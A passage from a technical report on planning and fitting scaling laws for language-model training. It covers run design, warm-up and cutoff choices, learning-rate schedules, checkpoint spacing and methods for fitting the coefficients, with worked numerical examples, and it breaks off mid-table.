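The design narrowly fails. The table repeats the calculation for other pairs, and its last column gives the exact formula's results for the ten sizes from the experiment, with α = 0.34.

| Tokens per parameter | V | τ | Margin V/τ | Exact condition number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
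| 1 and 5 | 0.0329 | 0.0290 | 1.13 | 148 |
| 20 and 100 | 0.0061 | 0.0128 | 0.48 | 80 |
| 20 and 200 | 0.0105 | 0.0125 | 0.84 | 42 |
| 20 and 400 | 0.0151 | 0.0123 | 1.22 | 27 |
| 5 and 200 | 0.0421 | 0.0151 | 2.8 | 21 |
| 1 and 200 | 0.149 | 0.0233 | 6.4 | 19 |

The approximation errs in both directions. The pair 20 and 200 misses the threshold but easily meets the target by the exact formula. The pair 1 and 5 meets the threshold but misses the target, and its exact number rises from 148 to 282 when the models are a thousand times larger. Kricheli and colleagues therefore use the threshold as a screen and decide by the exact number. That number also depends on the units used to count parameters and tokens, so the target of 100 is a convention.

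With the exponents and floor held fixed, the variance of the fitted B is roughly proportional to 1/V and to one over the number of runs, so doubling V reduces it about as much as doubling the number of runs. If the initial plan uses ratios of 20 and 100, raising the upper ratio to 400 multiplies V by about 2.4 and compute by 3.5, which is a poor use of compute. Reducing the lower ratio to 1 instead multiplies V by 21 and cuts compute by 16%.

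Very short runs may not follow the power law yet. At one token per parameter, the example model with batches of 500,000 tokens stops after 200 steps, probably still in warm-up. Five tokens per parameter gives it 1,000 steps, so training at 5 and 200 tokens per parameter is more realistic than training at 1 and 200.

For a fixed number of runs, the paper's recipe is to put half at each end of the range of ratios, with model sizes spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. Using intermediate ratios makes the terms harder to tell apart. For example, moving a third of the runs in the 20-and-400 design to a ratio of 90 cuts the margin from 1.22 to 0.84. A few intermediate runs are probably still worth including, because the recipe assumes that the formula is correct, and runs only at the extremes make it hard to detect if it isn't.

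Kricheli and colleagues also applied the threshold to published work. Among 206 candidates, they found 24 designs that they could reconstruct and that supported a law in both N and D. Eleven passed. Of the 13 that failed, three did so because they used a single ratio. Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, with ratios from 0.04 to 341, passed with a margin of 5.6. A ladder of small models for the OLMo project, at four ratios from 20 to 200, had a margin of 0.47. Most of the failures missed the target by less than a factor of four, so their fits determine the split between N and D poorly but are not useless.

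### Runs for a third term

A compute term makes greater demands. If every run has the same batch size and the same ratio, S is proportional to N and C to N², so all three power terms turn into powers of N. Varying the ratio separates the first two. The compute term, which depends on the product NS, shows up only in a comparison of four runs, two sizes at two lengths:

L(N₁, S₁) − L(N₂, S₁) − L(N₁, S₂) + L(N₂, S₂).

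This combination of four losses is zero if the effects of N and S add. Suppose the compute term contributes 0.20 to the loss of the smallest, shortest run and γ is 0.2. If the larger model has 16 times the parameters and the longer run has 16 times the steps, the combination equals 0.036. With factors of 100, it equals 0.072. If each loss has a standard deviation of 0.02 from the random seed, the combination has a standard deviation of 0.04. Detecting the compute term therefore takes about a hundredfold range in both N and S together with repeated runs, or a grid large enough to average out the noise. An L-shaped grid saves money by leaving out long runs of large models, but the combination can't be computed without the fourth loss, which comes from such a run.

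*Practical Scaling Laws* adds a third term, for overfitting, to the usual terms for model size and training length. The constants of this term come mainly from runs with little data or many repetitions. Hoffmann and colleagues' runs repeat almost no data, so they do not support the extra term. When the law was fitted to them, the overfitting term became a second power law in data and made up 64% of the sum of the power terms at the centre of the grid.

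### How many sizes, lengths and seeds

Three sizes at each of two ratios are the bare minimum for the five-constant law if the exponents are equal, and they leave only one spare measurement. *Gemstones* (McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt a common rule of thumb, from Choshen and colleagues, that five models are ample. McLeish and colleagues trained 22 models with 50 million to 2 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each and saved over 4,000 checkpoints. They picked five models that had close counterparts in Hoffmann and colleagues' study and refitted the additive law to each set of five. The exponent for the best model size rose from 0.51 to 0.61 on Hoffmann and colleagues' data and fell from 0.70 to 0.63 on their own.

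The fitted exponent also depends on which training lengths are included. When McLeish and colleagues dropped every checkpoint before 120 billion tokens, the exponent from the additive fit rose from 0.70 to 0.75. The exponent from fitting only the best models at each compute level rose much more, from 0.46 to 0.80.

Checkpoints from a single run provide losses at different training lengths without extra training. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000 the example model passes through every ratio from 5 to 50, although a checkpoint is equivalent to a finished run only under some learning-rate schedules. Checkpoints from one run also share a random seed, so a hundred of them contain much less information about noise than a hundred runs. Repeating a few configurations with different seeds estimates that noise directly. Repeats take the least compute with small models, but they should include at least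 one larger size in case the noise changes with scale.

The largest models use most of the compute. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, D grows in proportion to N, so compute grows as N². Six models, doubling in size from 10 to 320 million parameters and each trained at 200 tokens per parameter, need 1.6×10^20 FLOPs in total, or about 46 hours on a machine that sustains 10^15 operations a second. The largest model accounts for three quarters of that. Adding a run at 5 tokens per parameter for every size increases the total by 2.5%.

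Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning*, save compute by training all the models briefly, then repeatedly dropping the least promising and training the rest further. They report savings of up to 98.7% over exhaustive training. However, they fit a law for the lowest loss at each compute level. Fitting an additive law also requires the unpromising runs, such as small models trained for far too long, because those runs make it possible to separate its terms.

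### Tuning every model

Poor tuning can be mistaken for a scaling effect. If the small models have worse learning rates than the large ones, their losses are too high and extra parameters appear to help more than they do. Lourie and colleagues found that small models are harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would therefore find at least one such setting 28% of the time for the smaller model and 73% for the larger.

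They fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters after searching 4, 16, 64 or 256 settings per scale. No law was visible with 4 settings, and none was reliable with 16. The law was clear with 64 but extrapolated weakly, and it was accurate only with 256. Tuning separately for each combination of model size and token budget also halved the squared error on the 268-million-parameter test model.

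Because compute grows as N², a search of 256 settings is practical for the smallest models, where it matters most. In the six-model plan above, 256 runs of the smallest model use a quarter as much compute as one run of the largest.

### Counting parameters and compute

The decision to include embeddings in N or leave them out also affects the fitted exponents. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found that Hoffmann and colleagues' models closely follow

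total N = n + 47,491 × n^(1/3),

where n is the count without embeddings. Embeddings make up 83% of the total when n is one million, half at about ten million, 18% at 100 million and 1% at ten billion. A power law in one count is therefore not a power law in the other. The relationship bends over exactly the range that cheap experiments cover.

Pearce and Song tested whether this explained the disagreement over compute-optimal training by simulating loss curves from the Chinchilla law for the model sizes that Kaplan and colleagues had used. When they counted all parameters, the best model size grew as C^0.51. Leaving embeddings out of both N and C gave an exponent of 0.78, or 0.74 with Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, close to the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues reported. They then trained five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when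 they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left embeddings out. The models were tiny and had a context of only 16 tokens, but their agreement with the simulation still supports this explanation.

Lourie and colleagues compared six ways of counting and found that each gave a reasonable law. This is compatible with Pearce and Song's result, because Lourie and colleagues looked at predicted loss, which changes little near the best split, whereas Pearce and Song looked at the split itself. The method of analysis also matters. In McLeish and colleagues' data, leaving out embeddings moved the exponent from 0.70 to 0.71 in the additive fit and from 0.46 to 0.57 in the fit to the best models.

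Pearce and Song recommend counting all parameters. Lourie and colleagues leave out the input embedding, which needs almost no arithmetic, but include the output layer, which multiplies by all its weights. They also add an allowance for attention, so that C = 6ND holds exactly. Either convention works if N is defined the same way in the parameter term, the compute formula and the description of the model whose loss is being forecast.

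For ordinary model shapes, 6ND is usually close enough. McLeish and colleagues counted the operations in detail for models ranging from very deep and narrow to very shallow and wide, and got roughly 0.8 to 1.5 times 6ND. Unlike 6ND, a detailed count also depends on the model's shape. If a law's compute term uses the detailed count, it can reflect differences between deep and wide models, which then look like an effect of scale. Keeping the ratio of width to depth roughly constant across the runs avoids this.

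## Preparing the loss curves: warm-up, cutoff and learning-rate schedule

The additive law describes only some of the losses recorded at a training run's checkpoints. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rises at the start of a run and usually falls towards the end. Both changes affect the shape of the loss curve, and fitting the law without accounting for them gives wrong exponents and floors.

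### Why early checkpoints mislead

Most runs start with a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises from near zero to its peak, because full-sized updates to a new network can make training diverge. Updates at half the peak rate move the weights about half as far, so a linear warm-up of W steps is roughly equivalent to W/2 steps at the peak rate. After a 2,000-step warm-up, a model at step S has had the equivalent of about S − 1,000 steps at the peak rate.

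As an illustration, suppose the reducible loss is exactly proportional to (S − 1,000)^−0.3 and equals 1.00 at step 2,000. A power of S drawn through the losses at steps 2,000 and 4,000 has an exponent of about 0.48 instead of 0.3, because the step count doubles while the effective number of steps triples. Between steps 20,000 and 40,000 the apparent exponent is about 0.31. Those figures assume a known floor. If the floor has to come from the same curve, the errors are much larger:

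| Losses at steps | Exponent over the first doubling, true floor known | Exponent with a fitted floor | Fitted floor minus true floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| 10,000, 20,000, 40,000 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| 20,000, 40,000, 80,000 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.03 |

On logarithmic axes, the curve gets shallower as the shift of 1,000 steps matters less, and a raised floor flattens it in the same way. Forecasts can be too low or too high. At step 40,000, where the reducible loss is 0.33, extending the first two losses with the true floor gives 0.24, while extending the first three with a fitted floor gives 0.40.

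Replacing S with S − W/2 removes the whole error in this example, but real runs are less regular. *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (Tissue, Wang and Wang, 2024) reports unusually large gradients and unpredictable behaviour during warm-up. The loss can also go through a transient that has little to do with the learning rate. For classifiers of particle jets, *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026) finds that model size starts to limit the loss only after a few hundred million jets. Losses from before that point contain little information about larger runs.

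### Choosing the cutoff

The cutoff is the first step whose checkpoint enters the fit. A reasonable way to choose it is as follows.

1. Start with the end of the longest warm-up in any of the runs.
2. Add several later candidates, spaced by a constant factor, such as 2,000, 3,000, 4,500 and 6,800 steps.
3. Refit the law at each candidate and measure its error on the same held-out points every time.
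4. Keep the earliest candidate beyond which the exponents and the held-out error change by no more than the noise.

The held-out points have to stay fixed because late losses are easier to predict, and a later cutoff would otherwise look better than it is. Raising the cutoff also narrows the range of S. In a run of 10,000 steps, moving it from 2,000 to 5,000 shrinks that range from fivefold to twofold, which makes the step term hard to separate from the floor. Sometimes the constants keep changing however late the cutoff is. McLeish and colleagues' exponent, for example, was still changing when they dropped the first 120 billion of 350 billion tokens. In that case, the formula or the learning-rate schedule is a more likely cause than the cutoff.

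With models of different sizes, one also has to decide what to hold constant. The table shows three rules applied to models trained on 50 tokens per parameter, in batches of 500,000 tokens:

| Parameters | Run length | Drop the first 2,000 steps | Drop the first 10% | Drop the first 10 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1,000 steps | Nothing left | 100 steps dropped | Nothing left |
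| 100 million | 10,000 steps | 20% dropped | 1,000 steps dropped | Nothing left |
| 1 billion | 100,000 steps | 2% dropped | 10,000 steps dropped | 20% dropped |

A cutoff at a fixed step is the natural choice when every run has the same warm-up and batch size, and it is then also a fixed token count. If batch sizes differ, the two are no longer equivalent, and only the fixed step tracks the warm-up. A cutoff at a fixed fraction of the run works when the warm-up is also a fraction of the run, like the 8% in the particle-jet study. Otherwise it can leave part of the warm-up in the data from short runs. It also treats identical data differently. At a constant learning rate, runs planned for 10,000 and 100,000 steps follow the same curve for the first 10,000 steps, but a 10% cutoff keeps steps 1,000 to 10,000 of the shorter run and discards them from the longer one.

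### Evidence from 485 models

Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) ran the largest test of which checkpoints to keep, in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*. They collected losses from 485 published models in more than 40 families, with 1.9 million logged training steps, and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws. In each family, they fitted the Chinchilla form to the smaller models and predicted the largest model's losses at checkpoints after the first 30% of its training.

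Earlier studies mostly kept only the final loss from each run. Choshen and colleagues found that including intermediate checkpoints greatly improved predictions, and that using only the end of training gave consistently and significantly worse ones. They recommend using all checkpoints after roughly the first 10%. In a separate comparison, they dropped the first 10 billion tokens, and errors that had exceeded 15% for some families, including OPT and Pythia, fell to between 4% and 10%. Smaller cuts gave noisier results, and larger ones made almost no further difference. A 10-billion-token cutoff suits the large models in their collection but would remove all the data from a small run.

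They also predicted a model's final loss from its own earlier checkpoints. The parameter term is constant within a run, so only the data term needs extrapolating, and the final loss generally became predictable about a third of the way through. For a run the size of Chinchilla's, that is about 2×10^23 FLOPs. Because the forecast requires this much training first, it can help someone decide whether to continue a run, but not whether to start it.

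They also find that three combinations of the five fitted constants account for 99.5% of the variation between families, with A closely tied to α and B to β, and suggest that the law may need fewer constants. But these ties are partly arithmetic. A is the size of the parameter term for a model with one parameter, which is far smaller than any model measured, so a slightly larger α needs a much larger A to match the same losses.

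All these fits assume that the learning-rate schedule has a negligible effect. That was tolerable for their purpose because the researchers regard an error of 4% as about the best one can expect, partly since published losses vary by up to 3.5% between random seeds. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training typically cuts the loss by 1% to 3%, which is within a 4% error but too large to ignore in a forecast that must be accurate to within 0.5%.

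### When the warm-up itself is badly chosen

A cutoff can remove the checkpoints recorded during warm-up. It can't undo the effect of a poor warm-up on the rest of the run.

Kaplan and colleagues warmed up every model for 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced that choice with models of 5 to 901 million parameters, so the warm-up lasted 314 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 1.7 for the largest. At small compute budgets, the best training length for small models was shorter than the warm-up. They needed extra tokens to get past it, so the apparent optimum at those budgets had too many tokens and too few parameters. As the budget increased, the apparent optimum therefore grew slowly in tokens and quickly in parameters.

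Porian and colleagues corrected the Kaplan setup in stages, using over 900 runs on two text collections, and measured the exponent a in N* ∝ C^a each time:

| Setup | a on RefinedWeb | a on OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Output layer counted in N and C | 0.706 | 0.699 |
| Warm-up of N tokens | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Cosine decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 |
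| Optimizer settings tuned for each size, no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 |

Shortening the warm-up lowers this exponent by about 0.10, which is as large as many published disagreements about its value. A rule of one warm-up token per parameter gives the 100-million-parameter example model 200 steps of warm-up, whereas the Kaplan rule would use almost a third of its 10,000 steps.

Learning-rate decay mattered less than Hoffmann and colleagues had supposed. It lowered the loss substantially at every scale, but because it helped large and small models alike, it changed the exponent by only 0.03. Runs without decay are therefore adequate for choosing a model size, but not for forecasting the loss of a run that will use decay.

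A long warm-up is sometimes useful. In *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, Topollai and Choromanska (2026) trained models of 60, 100 and 350 million parameters at a constant learning rate after warm-ups of different lengths. At high peak rates, a longer warm-up often gave a worse loss than a shorter one early in training, but a better loss well after both warm-ups had ended. In the best run at each size, the warm-up took between 23% and 39% of the 128,000 steps. Dropping the first 10% of such a run would leave much of the warm-up in the fit.

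They explain this with a loss surface shaped like a bowl that is steep in some directions and shallow in others. In a direction of curvature h, one step at learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by |1 − ηh|. If ηh is 1.9 at the peak rate, each step overshoots and leaves 90% of the error. Halfway through the warm-up ηh is 0.95, and a step leaves only 5%. Warm-up therefore clears errors in steep directions that would persist at the peak rate, at the cost of slower progress in the shallow ones. The resulting law, with this report's S for the number of steps, is

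L = E + A/τ^p + K/[τ^q × (W + w₀)^s], with τ = S − W/2.

The first power term is the usual gain from training, with each warm-up step counted as half a step. The second is the persistent error, which shrinks with a longer warm-up. The small constant w₀ (32 steps) keeps this term finite when there is no warm-up.

Topollai and Choromanska fitted their law only to checkpoints after warm-up, up to step 32,000, and used it to choose a warm-up for runs of 50,000 to 128,000 steps. The chosen warm-ups gave losses on average 0.002 above the best one tested, compared with 0.014 for a fixed warm-up of 1,000 steps and 0.013 for a warm-up of 10% of the run. The law still beat both rules when it was fitted to only three short runs for each model size and peak learning rate, through 20,000 or 32,000 steps. This tests whether the law ranks warm-ups correctly, which is easier than predicting the loss.

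In an extension to one million steps, a 100-million-parameter model with a peak learning rate of 0.002 reached a final loss of 3.402 with a 1,000-step warm-up and 3.336 with the predicted warm-up of 160,000 steps. A cutoff that drops early steps cannot remove this difference of 0.066, because it is still present at the end of the run. If runs in the same fit have different warm-ups or poorly matched peak rates, those differences may account for part of the apparent scaling.

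### Checkpoints under a falling learning rate

Training at a high learning rate makes fast progress, but noisy updates keep the weights oscillating across the steep directions of the loss surface. Lowering the rate damps this motion, and the loss drops quickly. After warm-up, the standard cosine schedule spreads the decay over the rest of the run, lowering the rate along half a cosine wave from its peak to near zero at the last planned step.

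The planned length therefore affects every step. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) warns that a checkpoint halfway through a cosine run reflects a decay planned for a later endpoint, so it can't stand in for a checkpoint from a run of another length, such as the final checkpoint of a run half as long, which would have finished its decay by then. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* that a law fitted to final losses is biased when applied to intermediate steps.

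Kaplan and colleagues largely avoided this problem by accident. Their cosine decay lasted 131 billion tokens, and as Porian and colleagues point out, the learning rate falls by less than 1.5% in a run stopped before 10 billion tokens. The checkpoints from such a run are therefore nearly the same as those from a run with a constant learning rate.

### Constant rates with short cooldowns

With a constant learning rate, each checkpoint is equivalent to the end of a shorter run, so the whole curve after the cutoff can go into the fit. To get losses comparable with a fully decayed run, one branches from a saved checkpoint and lowers the rate to zero over a short cooldown, while the main run continues unaffected. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) applies this to a 210-million-parameter model trained for 200,000 steps, with a cooldown every 20,000.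 Cooldowns shorter than 20% of the run were enough to match the final loss of a cosine schedule.

Ten separate runs ending at 20,000, 40,000 and so on up to 200,000 steps would take 1.1 million steps in total. One constant-rate run with ten cooldown branches, each covering the last 20% of the steps to its endpoint, takes 380,000. However, a single peak learning rate may not suit both the short and long branches. In the particle-jet study, the best learning rate at a given batch size falls as the token budget grows.

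Losses before and after cooldown belong in separate fits, because mixing them would make the improvement from cooldown look like the effect of extra training. Fitting only the constant-rate losses and correcting for cooldown at the end takes less compute. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studied language models that generate text by filling in a corrupted passage step by step. It measured an almost constant improvement of 2.45% ± 0.14% from cooldown, so a single correction factor is enough for those models.

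A single correction may not be enough elsewhere. Tissue and colleagues compared runs with and without a final decay at 85 to 595 million parameters. The decay lowered the loss by 0.03 to 0.05, with larger drops for bigger models and longer training. In theory, the difference can be bigger. In *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed a simple solvable model in which a number s sets the task difficulty. When the peak learning rate is chosen to suit the amount of data D, the reducible loss falls as D^(−s/(s+1)) at a constant rate and roughly as D^(−s) under exponential decay. For s = 0.5 the exponents are 0.33 and 0.5, so no constant factor can convert one curve into the other. Running cooldowns at two or more model sizes and training lengths shows whether a single correction holds over the range of the fit.

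### Laws that include the schedule

Tissue and colleagues took the other route and put the learning rate into the formula, so that checkpoints from any part of a decaying run can be used. Their law for a model of fixed size is

L = E + A/F^α − G × Q.

F is the sum of the learning rates of all the steps so far and takes the place of S. Q measures how much the learning rate has come down. (In the paper, F is written S₁, Q is S₂ and G is C.) Q is the sum over all steps of a running total m, which starts at zero and at each step is multiplied by 0.999 and then increased by the latest drop in learning rate. A single drop of size δ adds δ to Q at once, 0.999δ at the next step and so on, for a total that approaches 1,000δ. This reproduces a delay observed in the paper, where the loss keeps falling for a while after the learning rate stops falling. At a constant learning rate, Q is zero and F is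 proportional to S, which leaves the ordinary floor and step term.

For a model of 594 million parameters with a peak rate of 0.0002, they fitted one constant-rate and one cosine run of 20,000 steps and got

L = 2.628 + 0.429/F^0.550 − 0.411 × Q.

A complete decay brings Q to about 0.2 and lowers the loss by 0.08, but a decaying run also accumulates a smaller F. The equation can be used to compare a cosine run at its midpoint with a finished cosine run of half the length, both decaying to zero:

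| Steps taken | Midpoint of a run twice as long | End of a run of this length | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 2.768 | 2.781 | −0.013 |
| 60,000 | 2.710 | 2.706 | +0.004 |
| 100,000 | 2.680 | 2.667 | +0.013 |

The midpoint checkpoint has trained at higher learning rates but has had only half the decay. The extra progress from the higher rates outweighs the missing decay in short runs but not in long ones, so the bias changes sign and subtracting a constant from every mid-run loss would not correct it. The last two rows extend the equation beyond the 60,000-step runs on which Tissue and colleagues tested it.

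In those tests the average error was 0.15% for a constant learning rate, 0.16% for cosine and 0.24% for a constant rate followed by a decay. It was 0.32% for a schedule that repeatedly raised the rate after lowering it, which none of the fitted runs did. To cover several model sizes, the law adds the usual B/N^β term and multiplies the decay term by a power of the parameter count N. The fitted exponent was 0.052, so the benefit of decay is about 13% larger for a model with ten times the parameters.

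Here too, a close fit can give misleading constants. Tissue and colleagues used the equation to generate final losses for cosine runs of 20,000 to 60,000 steps, then fitted a plain power law in S to them. The fit had an R-squared of 0.996, with a floor of 2.21 and an exponent of 0.207, but the equation implies a floor of about 2.55 for fully decayed runs and an exponent of 0.55.

Luo and colleagues replaced the decay term because, when they cut the learning rate abruptly, the benefit grew as a power law, approaching its limit more slowly than the exponential implied by Q. Their law has seven constants for a single model size. Its sum of learning rates includes the warm-up, so a linear warm-up counts for half its length. Tissue and colleagues count the full length, which makes a negligible difference for their 500-step warm-up but not for one of 3,000 steps. Luo and colleagues fitted their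 law to two runs of 24,000 steps and one of 16,000, then predicted the loss for other schedules and for runs of up to 72,000 steps. The mean absolute error was 0.0053 for a 400-million-parameter model, against 0.0071 for the law of Tissue and colleagues, and 0.0038 against 0.0068 for a 100-million-parameter model. Predictions got worse at high peak learning rates and over long runs.

Luo and colleagues also compared fitting whole loss curves with fitting only final losses. To predict the loss of a 128,000-step cosine run, they fitted their law to two complete 24,000-step curves, and a conventional law to the final losses of six cosine runs of about 15,000 to 72,000 steps. The whole-curve fit had less than a third of the error, and its training runs used about a fifth of the compute.

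Later work mostly refines these two laws. *Scaling and Transferability of Annealing Strategies in Large Language Model Training* (2025) uses runs with a constant rate and a final decay to predict cosine curves, with errors of 0.23% to 0.46%, and makes the reverse prediction with errors of 0.41% to 0.80%. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) fits its main law at a constant rate and then adds a decay term based on Q. *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2026) also lets the batch size vary during training. In its experiments with models of up to 300 million parameters, runs with the same ratio of batch size to learning rate had nearly the same loss once they had accumulated the same F. These experiments used plain gradient descent rather than AdamW, so the result may not carry over to ordinary language-model training.

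For a first fit, using constant-rate runs is simpler than using any of these laws, because it requires no extra constants. The schedule-aware laws are most useful when the runs already exist and used a cosine schedule.

### Smoothing and spacing

Validation losses on a large fixed text need little smoothing, but training losses are much noisier because each step uses a different batch. Porian and colleagues measured each run's validation loss on 160 million held-out tokens at a grid of compute values, each double the last. Where they had no validation loss, they used smoothed training loss.

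Loss curves are often smoothed with an exponential moving average, which gives older losses steadily less weight. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) sets the average's half-life to 1% of the run. In the 10,000-step example, that is 100 steps, and the average lags the current step by about 144 steps. Because the loss is falling, the smoothed value is too high. With the step term from the refitted Chinchilla law, the excess shrinks from about 0.03 at step 2,000 to 0.003 at step 10,000, so the curve looks steeper than it is. An average centred on each step avoids most of this lag, provided its window doesn't reach back into the warm-up or across the start of a cooldown.

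Evenly spaced checkpoints give too much weight to the end of a run. With a checkpoint every 100 steps from 2,000 to 10,000, 51 of the 81 fall in the last doubling, between steps 5,000 and 10,000. A run ten times longer adds about ten times as many points and can dominate a joint fit. Spacing the checkpoints by a constant factor solves both problems. A factor of 1.25 from step 2,000 gives eight checkpoints by step 9,537, and a run ten times longer adds only about ten more. If the saved checkpoints are evenly spaced, one can thin them to the same pattern or weight each in proportion to 1/S, where S is its step number. Thinning loses little information because neighbouring checkpoints from one run share most of their error.

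## Fitting the coefficients and their uncertainty

Fitting a scaling law means searching for the constants that bring its predictions closest to the measured losses. The result depends on how closeness is measured, where the search starts and when it stops. The best-known additive law was published with poorly fitted constants because the optimizer stopped too early.

### A fit by hand

Along one loss curve at a fixed batch size, the law in N and S is L = E + B/S^β, with the parameter term absorbed into E. Suppose the losses are 2.316 at step 1,000, 2.158 at step 4,000 and 2.079 at step 16,000. Three losses determine three constants, and because each step count is four times the one before, the calculation needs no software. Every fourfold increase in S divides the reducible loss by 4^β, so it also divides the drop from one loss to the next by 4^β:

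- drops in loss: 2.316 − 2.158 = 0.158 and 2.158 − 2.079 = 0.079
- 4^β = 0.158/0.079 = 2.00, so β = 0.50
- reducible loss left at step 16,000: 0.079/(2.00 − 1) = 0.079
- E = 2.079 − 0.079 = 2.00
- B = 0.316 × 1,000^0.50 = 10.0

At step 64,000 this law gives 2.00 + 10.0/253 = 2.040. Take that as the truth, and suppose that the last measurement comes out 0.01 too high or too low, which is half the usual variation between random seeds:

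| Loss at step 16,000 | Exponent | Floor | Forecast for step 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.069 | 0.41 | 1.95 | 2.019 |
| 2.079 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.040 |
| 2.089 | 0.60 | 2.04 | 2.059 |

The error in the forecast is about twice the measurement error, and the error in the floor is about four times as large as the measurement error. The quality of the fit doesn't reveal these errors, because three constants can match any of these sets of losses exactly. An error shared by the whole curve has a smaller effect. If the choice of seed raises all three losses by 0.01, the exponent stays at 0.50, and the floor and the forecast each rise by 0.01.

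### Choosing the objective

When there are more measured losses than constants to fit, no curve passes through every point, so fitting requires a rule for adding up the errors, called the objective. The simplest objective is the sum of squared differences between predicted and measured loss, which Choshen and colleagues used.

Hoffmann and colleagues compared the logarithms of the two losses instead. A difference of 0.01 between logarithms is an error of about 1%, so this objective measures relative error. *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?* (2026), a study of models that predict the forces between atoms, uses logarithms so that small, high-error runs dominate the fit less. The effect is milder for language models, whose losses vary less. With squared errors, switching to logarithms makes the same absolute error count 6.25 times as much at a loss of 2 as at a loss of 5.

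Taking logarithms of the law and fitting a straight line ignores the floor. Li and colleagues found this method very common and advise against it, because taking logarithms also changes the distribution of the errors.

Squaring makes outliers expensive, since one run that misses by 10% costs as much as a hundred runs that miss by 1%. The Huber loss limits this. For an error z and a threshold δ, the cost is

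- z²/2 if |z| ≤ δ
- δ × (|z| − δ/2) if |z| > δ

Beyond the threshold, the penalty grows linearly with the error. With Hoffmann and colleagues' threshold of 0.001, a 10% error is penalised about ten times as much as a 1% error. At a loss of 3, this threshold is an error of 0.003, well below the variation between seeds. Most points therefore lie in the linear part, and the fit nearly minimises the average absolute error. Hoffmann and colleagues found that larger thresholds made the law fit the small runs too closely and predict larger held-out runs poorly, while smaller thresholds didn't affect the predictions. Schaipp got more stable constants for the Chinchilla form with a threshold of 0.00001, but slightly preferred 0.001 for the seven-constant law.

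The choice of objective often matters less than the attention it gets suggests. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fits the Chinchilla form to the same runs twice, once with the Huber loss and once with squared error and a different optimizer. The errors averaged roughly 9% and 11%, respectively, on held-out runs with up to 1,024 times the compute, and were almost equal on another held-out set. The paper scores both fits by Huber loss, which slightly favours the fit that minimised it.

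### Searching for the minimum

Measuring each resource relative to a typical value before the search makes the best curve easier to find without changing it. For example, with a reference of N₀ = 100 million parameters, the parameter term becomes A₀ × (N₀/N)^α, where A₀ is the size of the term at N₀. In the refitted Chinchilla law, using this reference for N and 5 billion tokens for D changes the coefficients from 482 and 2,085 to 0.80 and 0.59. In the original units, raising α by 0.01 requires a 20% larger A to keep the loss of a 100-million-parameter model the same, whereas A₀ needs no adjustment.

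The coefficients and the floor should also stay positive, so Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their logarithms. Written this way, the Chinchilla law becomes

log L = log[exp(log A − α log N) + exp(log B − β log D) + exp(log E)],

and any value of log A gives a positive A. The floor can still shrink to almost nothing, as Schaipp's did. Such a value is a warning about the data or the formula rather than a real estimate.

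L-BFGS is a common optimizer for this problem. From a starting guess, it calculates the gradient, which gives the change in the objective for a small change in each constant. It estimates the objective's curvature from how the gradient changed over the last few steps, then uses the gradient and curvature to choose the next step. It stops when the improvement or the gradient falls below a set tolerance.

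L-BFGS only moves downhill, so it can end in a local minimum that is worse than the best one. The standard remedy is to run it from many starting points and keep the solution with the lowest objective. Hoffmann and colleagues used all 4,500 combinations of five values for each exponent, five for log E, and six each for log A and log B. Schaipp fitted the seven-constant law from 5,000 starting points drawn at random from a larger grid.

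Mlodozeniec and Frei measured how well this works using a slower search that can prove how close a solution is to the best possible. They divide the space of constants into boxes, with the constants rescaled so that increasing any of them increases the prediction for every run. The lowest and highest predictions in a box are therefore at the corners where all the constants are smallest and largest. If even the most favourable predictions within that range give a worse objective than the best solution so far, they discard the box. Otherwise they split it and repeat. On four published collections of runs, the usual procedure with 3,125 starts ended with an objective 2% to 180% above the minimum. On the Llama 3 runs, 32 starts gave a better solution than 3,125.

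A lower objective still doesn't guarantee a reliable forecast. In Mlodozeniec and Frei's synthetic example, two laws had objectives within 1% of the minimum, but at 300 times the fitted range, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed 75-fold. It is therefore worth keeping every solution whose objective is close to the lowest and comparing their forecasts. If the forecasts disagree, more informative runs are needed.

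### Solving for the coefficients exactly

Fitting is much easier with squared error on the loss itself. If α and β are fixed, N^−α and D^−β are known for each run, and the law is linear in E, A and B. Ordinary least squares then solves for these three coefficients exactly, without starting values, so the search only has to cover α and β.

The same method works on the three-loss curve. Each row of the table below fixes the exponent and solves for the other two constants, with S measured in thousands of steps:

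| Exponent | Floor | Coefficient | Largest miss | Forecast for step 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.889 | 0.423 | 0.010 | 2.010 |
| 0.4 | 1.959 | 0.356 | 0.005 | 2.026 |
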